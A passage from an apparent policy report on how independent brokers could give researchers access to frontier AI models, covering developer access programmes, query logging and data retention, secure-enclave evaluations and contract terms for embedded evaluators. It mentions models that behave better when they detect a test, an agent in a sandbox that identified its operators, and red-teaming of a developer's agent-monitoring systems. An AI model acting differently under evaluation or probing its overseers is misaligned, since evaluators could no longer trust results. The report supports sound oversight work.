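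## Checking which researchers and questions are admitted

A broker whose staff have no ties to developers may still turn away the research that developers like least, because its staff can only approve projects that the developers' terms allow. Anyone judging a broker should first read the terms of the developers' own access programmes, because the broker will pass those terms on unless it has negotiated better ones.

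### The general research programmes

OpenAI says its Researcher Access Program provides up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months and work only on publicly available models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits applications to people who have a current post at a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, and who are in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit its own research priorities. It reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so somebody who just misses a review can wait about four months.

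Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on topics that Anthropic ranks highly in safety and alignment (making a model pursue the goals people intend). In 2025 Anthropic ruled out access to non-public or experimental models through this programme. Neither company's programme would give our researcher the activations she wants.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both more generous to people who use AI for science than to people who study AI. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for each scientific project, fifty times OpenAI's maximum for a study of its models. This preference is innocent, since a medical discovery benefits everyone as well as the company's reputation. But a broker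 that boasts about the value of its credits should say how much of that value goes to research on AI.

The science credits also come with unusual conditions. Under the August 2026 rules, Anthropic can use recipients' names and photographs in its advertising, where the law allows, and recipients must take part in its surveys and interviews. A researcher who plans to criticise the company may not want to appear in its advertisements.

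| Programme | Who may apply | Subjects | What they get | How the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Affiliated researchers and research non-profits in supported countries | Seven listed areas; suggestions welcome | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | Quarterly, with an email to each applicant; offers appeals only over suspended accounts |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Topics Anthropic ranks highly | Free credits for standard models | Monthly, as of 2024 |
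| Anthropic's AI for Science | Researchers outside a list of excluded countries, including China, Iran and Russia | Science, after a biosecurity check | Up to $50,000 per project | At its sole discretion; decisions are final |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Authorised security work | Fewer blocked requests | Within two days or two weeks for most tiers; applicants can try again after seven days |

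### Special access for cybersecurity and biology

Frontier models block many requests that could help an attacker, including some from people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the blocks for approved users in three tiers. The lowest, for defensive work such as analysing malware, is open to individuals. The middle tier allows organisations to develop attacks and test systems with the owner's permission. The highest covers work on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

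The programme is clearer than the general ones because Anthropic publishes what evidence it wants from applicants and how long it aims to take to decide. For example, a security firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised testing accreditation. Anthropic promises applicants a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise reasons for a refusal. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

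The arrangements for biology are less settled. In August 2026 Anthropic said that biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on a scheme to give life scientists access to its stronger Mythos-class models. According to Anthropic, applicants for its rare disease grants could get exemptions if their projects triggered the biology filters.

OpenAI has comparable schemes. In 2025 it described a special access programme for life science institutions alongside GPT-5, and in February 2026 it announced Trusted Access for Cyber. Its cybersecurity grant programme is a different kind of scheme, in which OpenAI asks applicants whether they want a full grant or only credits.

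These schemes help people who want to use a model but do little for those who want to test it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to jailbreak a model (trick it into breaking its own rules) or train another AI model on its outputs without the company's prior authorisation. Safety researchers routinely do both. A firm that gets approval to use Claude in an authorised attack on a bank's systems therefore still needs separate permission to attack Claude itself. OpenAI's researchers must follow its usage policies too.

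### Open exclusions and quiet ones

An open exclusion is one that applicants can read and dispute, such as a list of countries. Some have good reasons, including sanctions law and the danger of helping someone build a weapon. Others are more debatable, such as OpenAI's requirement that applicants have an affiliation, which excludes independent researchers however good their work is.

Exclusions are harder to challenge when nobody has been refused. OpenAI lists seven research areas: alignment, fairness and representation, societal impact, interdisciplinary research, interpretability (how models work inside), misuse, and robustness. The list doesn't mention labour, copyright, privacy or the company's own conduct, such as whether it carries out the safety tests it has promised. These topics aren't banned, since OpenAI says it welcomes other suggestions and a study of jobs could count as societal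 impact. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a day applying for $1,000 will probably choose a question in a listed area.

Other OpenAI programmes fill part of the gap. Researchers can ask its Economic Research Exchange for data on how people use OpenAI's products, though OpenAI wants each proposal to explain how it fits the programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that the fellowship accepts people from social science and privacy research. Fellows get a stipend, credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to internal systems. Labour and privacy researchers can therefore apply to these programmes, but there is no obvious programme for someone studying copyright or OpenAI's conduct.

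A small change of wording can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* once described its access programme as for "safety- and societal impacts-minded researchers". By August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen listed its subjects as only safety and alignment. Anthropic may not have meant anything by the change, but a sociologist who read the newer description would reasonably conclude that the programme was not meant for them.

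A founder or funder could test a broker's topic list by taking ten published studies that embarrassed an AI company and checking which topic each would have fitted under. If most fit only under "other", the list needs more topics.

### What reviewers found in 2024, and what has changed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had researcher access programmes, while Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. Researchers told the team there was an incentive to work on less important problems. For example, someone worried about a company's reaction might test a model's text but not its more provocative images. The team admitted that its sample left out people who had been put off entirely, so it may understate the problem.

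For the Mozilla Foundation's report, Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed outside researchers that spring and examined six of the same companies, leaving out Meta. They concluded that developers could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Cohere, for instance, wanted projects that would end in a peer-reviewed publication, which would discourage most journalists and campaign groups. The report establishes that developers could exclude unwelcome research, but it doesn't establish how often they did, because its evidence came from published terms and interviews rather than acceptance figures.

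Some of this has improved. In 2024 OpenAI didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, but it now emails everyone after a review. Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six companies shared information about how people used their models. OpenAI's economics programme now at least lets researchers request that information. Anthropic used to offer its safety researchers no exemption from its usage policy and now runs formal exemption schemes, though for other kinds of work.

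The wait at OpenAI has grown, however. In 2024 it processed applications within four to six weeks. It now reviews them quarterly and then takes about four to six weeks to deliver the credits. The companies also still choose who gets in, and none of the programmes in the table promises to tell rejected applicants why.

### How a broker inherits a developer's limits

Companies donated credits to the pilot of NAIRR, a US research resource, and some of these came with conditions. Harrington and Vermeulen found that Anthropic's donation was for climate-related projects and excluded evaluations of Claude or research on it. Even fair reviewers could not have used those credits for a study of Claude. OpenAI's condition was nearly the opposite, since its donation was mostly for safety research. A researcher's chances would therefore have depended on which company's model she wanted to study.

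Usage terms also apply to anyone a broker lets in. Anthropic's policy forbids users to provide access to people in unsupported regions or to anyone Anthropic has banned. A broker that accepted these terms would have to enforce bans it had no part in deciding.

The cybersecurity scheme is even less suited to brokers. An approved organisation can apply to do security work for clients, but the clients must not prompt the model themselves, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that would let them. So a broker apparently can't get approval once and share its access with researchers it has vetted. Each researcher would have to apply to Anthropic, which would put Anthropic back in charge of vetting.

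Suppose 180 of the example broker's 240 applications concern technical safety and 60 concern company conduct. The staff approve half of each group. The developers then supply access for all 90 approved safety projects but only six of the 30 approved conduct projects.

| Stage | Technical safety | Company conduct | Conduct studies as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 180 | 60 | 25% |
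| Approved by staff | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Given access by developers | 90 | 6 | 6% |

Overall, half of the safety applications succeed, compared with a tenth of the conduct applications. The whole difference arises after the staff make their decisions, so a report on those decisions alone would make the broker look even-handed.

If half of the conduct researchers hear about this and don't apply the next year, the broker receives 30 conduct applications instead of 60. At the same success rates, three conduct projects get access, or 3% of all projects. The number of failed conduct applications drops from 54 to 27, though, which could be mistaken for progress. Even if the developers stopped refusing these projects altogether, conduct studies would make up only 14% of the total until the missing researchers started applying again.

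Topic figures can also miss exclusions. Our researcher's study of whether developer A's model behaves better during tests counts as technical safety, yet it could embarrass developer A more than many conduct studies. If developer A refused her and accepted a safety project that couldn't embarrass it, none of the figures in the table would change. Before anyone decides whether to admit a study, the broker should also record whether it could produce findings that the developer wouldn't like.

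The gap may also have innocent causes. Conduct studies often need internal documents, and some of those contain personal data or legal advice that a company has good reason to withhold.

### Evidence that sponsors shape research agendas

Research on other industries suggests that this kind of selection is common. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that industry tended to favour questions about products and activities it could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers described their own experience and were generally aware that funding could influence their choice of topic.

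The comparisons of topics can't show that money changed what anyone studied, because companies may have funded people who already worked on those questions. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but many became public through lawsuits, so they probably come from the worst-behaved industries.

In the best-known case, American cigarette companies set up a research committee in 1954 that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists chose many of its grants, and much of the money went to respectable work on the basic biology of disease, which had little to do with smoking. The companies' lawyers chose other projects. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero et al., 1995) describes this from internal documents. The scientists on the board could judge every proposal honestly and still help the industry, because the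 programme as a whole directed attention away from cigarettes.

Nothing comparable has come to light about AI developers' access programmes. OpenAI invites research on how people could misuse its models and on whether those models have objectives of their own, whereas a cigarette company trying to protect itself would have been unlikely to invite the equivalent. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that good reviewers don't guarantee a good set of questions.

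### The dispute over catastrophic and everyday risks

Even a broker that developers do not influence has to decide which risks to prioritize. Kalkar and colleagues complain that people designing independent verification bodies have concentrated on frontier companies and catastrophic risks and done little about everyday harm. Several laws and bills have the same focus. Illinois will require yearly audits covering catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require checks on the same subject every six months.

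They mainly argue that a model's danger depends on where people use it. An employer might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the first use may need an independent check. Testing the model alone before release would give little evidence of whether the screening was fair. They worry about capture by an ideology as well as by an industry, and they think lawmakers, not the verification bodies, should decide which systems need checking.

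There is a good case for putting catastrophic risks first. Society can investigate and fix an unfair hiring system and compensate the people it harmed, but it may not recover from an engineered pandemic. Tests for the worst dangers often need deep access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can supply. People who study everyday harm can often work with released models, court records or interviews, and employment and privacy already have regulators. A survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite gives this view some support. Respondents found verification bodies useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak.

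Giving priority to catastrophic-risk studies doesn't necessarily suit developers. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon might delay a release and hurt the developer far more than an awkward study of working conditions. But it would also advertise the model's capabilities, whereas evidence about copyright or broken promises may end up in a lawsuit. The priority isn't itself evidence of capture, but it is suspicious if developers wrote it into their contracts, or if the broker uses it to refuse studies of developers' conduct without insisting on the catastrophic-risk studies that developers resist.

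Studies of catastrophic risk and studies of conduct often need different kinds of access, so they compete less than they seem to. Catastrophic risk studies could get priority for white-box access to unreleased models, which is scarce, while conduct studies can often use credits for released models, which are not. Giving each of the 60 conduct applicants $1,000 in credits would cost $60,000, or 1% of the example broker's $6 million budget. The broker could buy those credits itself, without a donation or a developer's topic list, although the usage policies would still apply.

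Some studies of developers' conduct need more than credits. Checking whether developer A ran the tests it promised, for example, requires the test records, which researchers can't get by querying the model. If a broker admits such questions, its supply contracts should cover documents as well as model access, because otherwise researchers can't answer them.

### The records a broker should publish

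Twice a year, a broker should publish:

- The number of applications, staff approvals and projects that received access, by topic and by developer.
- Who refused each unsuccessful application, the broker or the developer, and the main reason. The categories could be security, weak methods, lack of capacity, an excluded topic or country, and "no reason given".
- How many researchers got access only after narrowing their question or accepting a shallower level of access.
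- Every topic, country or type of researcher that a supply contract excludes.
- The number of appeals, who decided them, how long they took and how many succeeded.
- The titles of the projects that went ahead, unless a title would reveal a security flaw. Otherwise a broker could improve its figures by approving trivial conduct studies.

The broker should assign each application a topic when it arrives. If staff do this after the decision, a refused study of developer A's conduct can easily end up under "miscellaneous". The broker should also count people who enquire but don't apply, and ask a sample of them why, because the other records can't show how many researchers a topic list has discouraged.

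A table by topic could identify the few people who ask for white-box access to an unreleased model. The broker could combine several years of data, or ask those researchers whether they mind being identifiable. It should still give each applicant full reasons for its decision in private.

An appeal should go to someone who was not involved in the original decision, with a deadline of perhaps a month. In the example, appeals could reopen the 30 conduct applications that the staff refused, but not the 24 that the developers refused. Only a law, or a public authority with the power to vet researchers, could overrule a developer that has kept the right to refuse. The broker can discourage refusals by negotiating a clause in advance. Longpre and colleagues drafted a suitable one, in which a company promises not to limit research on the grounds that it "may be against the interests of our company".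 If developer A signed that clause and then refused 24 conduct studies without explanation, the broker would have good grounds for a complaint and figures to support it.

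## Finding out what developers see of researchers' queries

If developer A accepts our researcher's study and gives her access, every query she sends passes through its servers, so developer A may be able to follow the study while she is still running it. Anyone judging a broker should trace a single query to find out who keeps a copy, for how long, who can read it, and whether it can be linked to the researcher.

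### One query, there and back

Our researcher writes her prompts in pairs to compare the model's behaviour in and out of tests. Both prompts set the same task, but only one contains signs of a test. She sends the first pair to the broker's gateway, a server that checks her login and forwards her queries under the broker's API key. The gateway has to record her name, her project and the time of each request, because the broker is responsible for any misuse. It may also store the text of her queries. Unless the broker restricts access, anyone who administers the server can read that text, including a staff member who is discussing a job with developer A.

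The developer sees from the key which organisation sent the query. If the broker opens a separate account for each project, the developer can also tell the studies apart. OpenAI classes account details, billing records, usage statistics and the profiles of people who use its services directly as "system data", separate from customers' content. A gateway can keep the researcher's profile out of these records, but the developer still sees the number and timing of the queries.

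Automated filters then check the prompt and the model's answer. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompt, the answer and the filters' results in its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It doesn't train on this data unless the customer opts in. OpenAI keeps content from some features until the customer deletes it. These features include file uploads, batches of queries, fine-tuning jobs and OpenAI's own tool for running evaluations, so a researcher who wants to keep a test secret should probably avoid that tool.

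Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this applies even if the customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform, the cloud company holds the retained data. By default, no Anthropic staff can read it. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each viewing is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic may keep flagged material for more than 30 days.

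These rules affect safety researchers more than most customers, because researchers' tests often contain what the filters are designed to flag. The developer's staff are therefore more likely to read a safety researcher's queries than a retailer's.

The answer returns by the same route, so the developer and the gateway can each keep both the question and the answer. The published terms cover ordinary API use, but our researcher also wants activations, which would need a special connection. The broker's contract therefore has to state who keeps the activations and for how long.

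### When the developer promises to keep nothing

Under zero data retention, a company discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could keep offering this for its most advanced models, while Anthropic was requiring business customers to accept 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic has since made temporary exceptions.

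| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | For how long | Who at the developer may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts, answers, filter results | Up to 30 days, or until deleted for some features | Staff, for abuse monitoring |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Account and usage data; images flagged as possible child abuse | Discards other content after processing on eligible features | Reviewers of flagged images |
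| OpenAI, "Safety Retention" | Content flagged as a possible breach of its rules | No fixed period in the published terms | Human reviewers |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers | 30 days, longer if flagged | A few approved reviewers, normally after a flag |

A broker would have trouble relying on zero retention. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and zero retention doesn't cover uploaded files, batches, fine-tuning jobs or the evaluation tool. OpenAI can also withdraw a model from the arrangement with written notice to the customer. It may then move the customer to Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

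Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the temporary exception is available to eligible customers for "their own internal business applications". A broker that passes access on to outside researchers doesn't obviously qualify, though Anthropic says some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the exception.

A researcher also cannot check that the company keeps its promise. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, pointed out that it was unclear whether developers used zero retention for outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that they did.

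### What the queries reveal

Anyone who read twenty of our researcher's paired prompts could work out her hypothesis and would also have her test items. Because the answers appear beside the prompts, they could calculate the difference between the two versions and know her result as early as she does. They could also see which ideas she tried and dropped.

Removing her name may not hide who she is. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent could explore a whole environment, which offers more information than a list of prompts, but a long study also contains many small clues.

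The best-documented harm is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of the 31 models they examined. This shows that contamination is common, but the questions may not have leaked through API logs, since many benchmarks are on the public internet.

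Fear of contamination has already changed how people test models. For example, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of their well-known reasoning puzzles instead of the fully private set, because queries to a commercial API expose the questions.

A developer might also fix its model's behaviour on the test items without fixing the underlying problem. Bucknall and colleagues recall a similar case at Volkswagen, whose software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, then changed how the car ran. There is also evidence of AI companies optimising for a known test. One developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. There seems to be no public case of a developer using a researcher's logged queries this way.

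Our researcher can guard against it by holding back some of her items. Suppose she writes 400 and sends half during the study. The model misbehaves on 60 of those 200. Developer A announces a fix, and the model then misbehaves on 10 of the same items. She now sends the other 200. If the model misbehaves on about 10 of these too, developer A has fixed the problem. If it misbehaves on 54, the fix works mostly on the items she had already sent.

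Some fear that developers use researchers' queries to prepare rebuttals, but this has not been shown. A company that knew a study's result three weeks early could brief journalists or publish a more flattering study first. But early knowledge can also help research. After an audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. This is a good reason for researchers to consult the developer when they choose to, but it does little to justify letting the developer read their work throughout.

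Some testers told Longpre and colleagues that they avoided work that might provoke a company, but nobody has measured how much of this self-censorship comes from logging. A broker could ask its researchers which queries they decided not to send, and why.

### FrontierMath: a developer that owned the test

A developer that already has a benchmark's questions doesn't need logs to see them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3 with a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025).

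On the same day, the public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

Epoch AI then explained more fully, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch accepted that it should have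 told them more systematically.

The holdout set was weaker than Besiroglu's description of it as "unseen-by-OpenAI" suggested. Epoch later said that it was still finalising the set's 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Withholding the solutions offers some protection in mathematics, where solving the problems is the hard part. It would offer almost none to our researcher, because her test has no secret answers and developer A would have the whole test once it had her prompts.

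None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But outsiders could not judge o3's striking score from a verbal promise, and the secrecy made them trust the score less. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. A broker should go further and refuse any contract that gives a developer ownership of a researcher's test or control over when the public learns who paid for it.

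### What each protection leaves exposed

| Protection | What it hides from the developer | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual limits on use | Nothing | All queries and answers; the researcher relies on the developer's word |
| Zero data retention | Past queries and answers | Content during processing, account data, and whether the developer really deletes it |
| Shared gateway | The researcher's name and account | All queries and answers, which may identify her anyway |
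| Secure hardware | Queries and answers, if the system works as designed | That a test is taking place, and any test code the developer must approve |
| The broker's own machines | Everything | Nothing to the developer, but the broker needs a copy of the model |

Contractual limits still help, because they make misuse a breach that the broker can act on. The contract with developer A should bar it from training on researchers' queries or passing them to its communications, policy or product teams, possibly with an exception for urgent dangers. The broker should also ask for a record of every time someone at developer A opens the logs. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations such records, along with customer-controlled encryption keys.

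A shared gateway hides researchers poorly when few projects study the same topic. The example broker obtained access for 96 projects in a year. If it sends all their queries under one key, a developer that couldn't read the queries would have a one-in-96 chance of guessing which project sent a given one. But the developer can read them. If only two of the projects study how models behave during tests, its chance of guessing who sent a query on that subject is one in two. If one of those two projects finished in March, any query on the subject in April must come from the other. Unusual topics may also be the ones that most need protection.

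The broker can accidentally undermine the gateway by publishing a project's title while the study is running, because the developer may then be able to work out who is behind the queries. The broker should hold back each title until that project has stopped sending queries.

A broker can run a model with public weights on its own machines, so the developer sees none of the researchers' queries. To do the same with a closed model, the broker would need a copy of the weights, which are the developer's most valuable asset. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

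### Secure hardware and OpenMined's pilots

Secure hardware is meant to let a researcher test a model without revealing her prompts to the developer or getting access to the model itself. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the researcher each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the researcher sends in her prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

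The signature proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program doesn't copy the prompts and send them out. This is straightforward if both sides can read all the code, but developers want to keep secret some of the code that runs their models. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide sensitive parts of the code, provided that software can confirm that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

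The non-profit OpenMined has led the main attempts to make this work with AI developers. In 2024 it ran a pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and both organisations had to approve the code. The pilot tested whether two organisations could get through the process when no secrets were at risk.

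The pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real confidential data. AVERI, the auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the responses.

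Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) likewise wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator’s test prompts". The technical report gives a more cautious account. Google had not replaced all of its proprietary code, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. Hiding the prompts from Google therefore depended partly on trusting Google. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a first attempt. A broker that wanted stronger protection would choose a host and a verification service unconnected to the developer.

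The August pilot also used a small model and ordinary prompts, whereas our researcher needs activations, which slow the model down. Tinfoil (2026), which sells secure hosting, reports a test by the Brussels organisation Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Running it in secure hardware with tools for inspecting its internals added 33–38% overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a figure below 5% for the hardware alone. An earlier prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on graphics chips, because its secure hardware had none. With modern chips, the overhead is acceptable for most studies.

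Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review now holds up the work more than computing does. A broker could reduce these delays by negotiating one agreement and one approved set of software with each developer, then reusing them for many projects. The broker might also find a public partner. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research private evaluation methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

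### Why developers want to watch

Developers have good reasons to monitor queries. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, or when a spying campaign is spread over weeks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without looking for unusual activity. A developer that checked each query separately and then deleted it would miss much of this misuse.

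Research access adds further risks. Evaluators may get a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues list capability reconstruction, in which an outsider copies what a model can do, among the dangers of outside access. A shared gateway makes misuse harder for the developer to spot, because someone using a researcher's stolen login is hidden among 95 legitimate projects, some of which send alarming prompts on purpose.

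If a broker wants developer A to stop reading its researchers' queries, it has to offer to do the monitoring itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which a neutral intermediary sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They warned that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy.

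Both companies have since designed versions of this for business customers. Under Anthropic's scheme, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated systems look for patterns in the logs and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a warning. Customers who want to appeal can show OpenAI the content. Anthropic developed its scheme with large banks, among others, so a developer that refuses a broker the same terms should explain why.

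The broker would need a few additions, because banks monitor their own employees and a broker would be monitoring outsiders:

- Before a study starts, the researcher files a short plan stating what kinds of alarming prompts she will send and roughly how many.
- The broker stores queries and answers for 30 days under its own encryption keys, and the automated system checks them for patterns.
- Two or three reviewers with no ties to the developer compare each warning with the researcher's plan. The broker records every time they open her data and lets her see the record.
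- If the plan doesn't explain a serious warning, the broker suspends the project immediately and tells the developer the category and severity. It shares the content if the reviewers find real misuse or the developer needs it to stop the harm.
- Once a year, an outside security firm checks whether the broker catches planted examples of misuse, and the developer sees the results.

The reviewers' workload depends mostly on how often safety research sets off the filters. If each of the 96 projects sends 10,000 queries a year and the system flags 0.5% of them, the reviewers get 4,800 warnings. At five minutes each, these take 400 hours to review, or about a quarter of one person's working year. If the system flags 5%, the reviews take 4,000 hours, which is more than two of the broker's twenty staff could do in a year. The reviewers would then have to assess warnings in groups, project by project.

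This arrangement has two weaknesses. The broker can't see all of an attack that also uses accounts elsewhere, so the developer still needs the category and severity of serious warnings to connect them with its own. The broker would also hold the unpublished work of 96 projects in one place, which would attract thieves and tempt staff who want a job at a developer to leak it. The broker should delete the logs on time and let researchers keep their own copies.

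If developer A won't accept monitoring by the broker, the next best option is for only its security team to hold the logs and for the broker to receive a monthly record of who opened them. Our researcher would still have to trust developer A, but she would know who had opened her queries before she published.

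## Negotiating scope and publication rights

A developer that can't read a researcher's queries may still decide what she studies and what she can publish, through the contract that she or her broker signs before the work starts. Evaluation organisations, not brokers, have done most of the recent bargaining over such contracts. Their contracts were for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with employee-like access.

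### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish research only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information included the testers' own work product, any output from a model still unreleased on the planned publication date, and the terms of the contract.

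The last item may have mattered most. A tester who thought OpenAI had cut something important needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers which clause had allowed the cut.

OpenAI said that it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depended on the results. METR and Apollo Research both published reports after such reviews, so approval was possible. But a developer with the right to approve a report for accuracy has the final say on any disputed fact, including those it would least want published.

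### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, the pilot showed that embedded assessments were feasible and valuable, though it covered only a narrow range of Anthropic's activity.

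The second was the six-day Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI in July and August, which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators could not query the main model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Limits like these shape a report before anyone edits it. The investigators could study records of the model's actions, but they couldn't run the model again to test an explanation.

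### The September pledges

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The quoted phrases left open who would decide what counts as a secret.

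The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed embedded assessments the same month, provided that no frontier developer owned or governed the evaluator. Apollo Research wanted access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising each assessment around specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the findings little weight.

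Anthropic was the first to announce a partner. On 18 September it said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead evaluations inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

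OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors four days later. One gives the company time before publication to fix the problems assessors find (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for flaws an attacker could use, as long as it has a limit.

### The argument over publication

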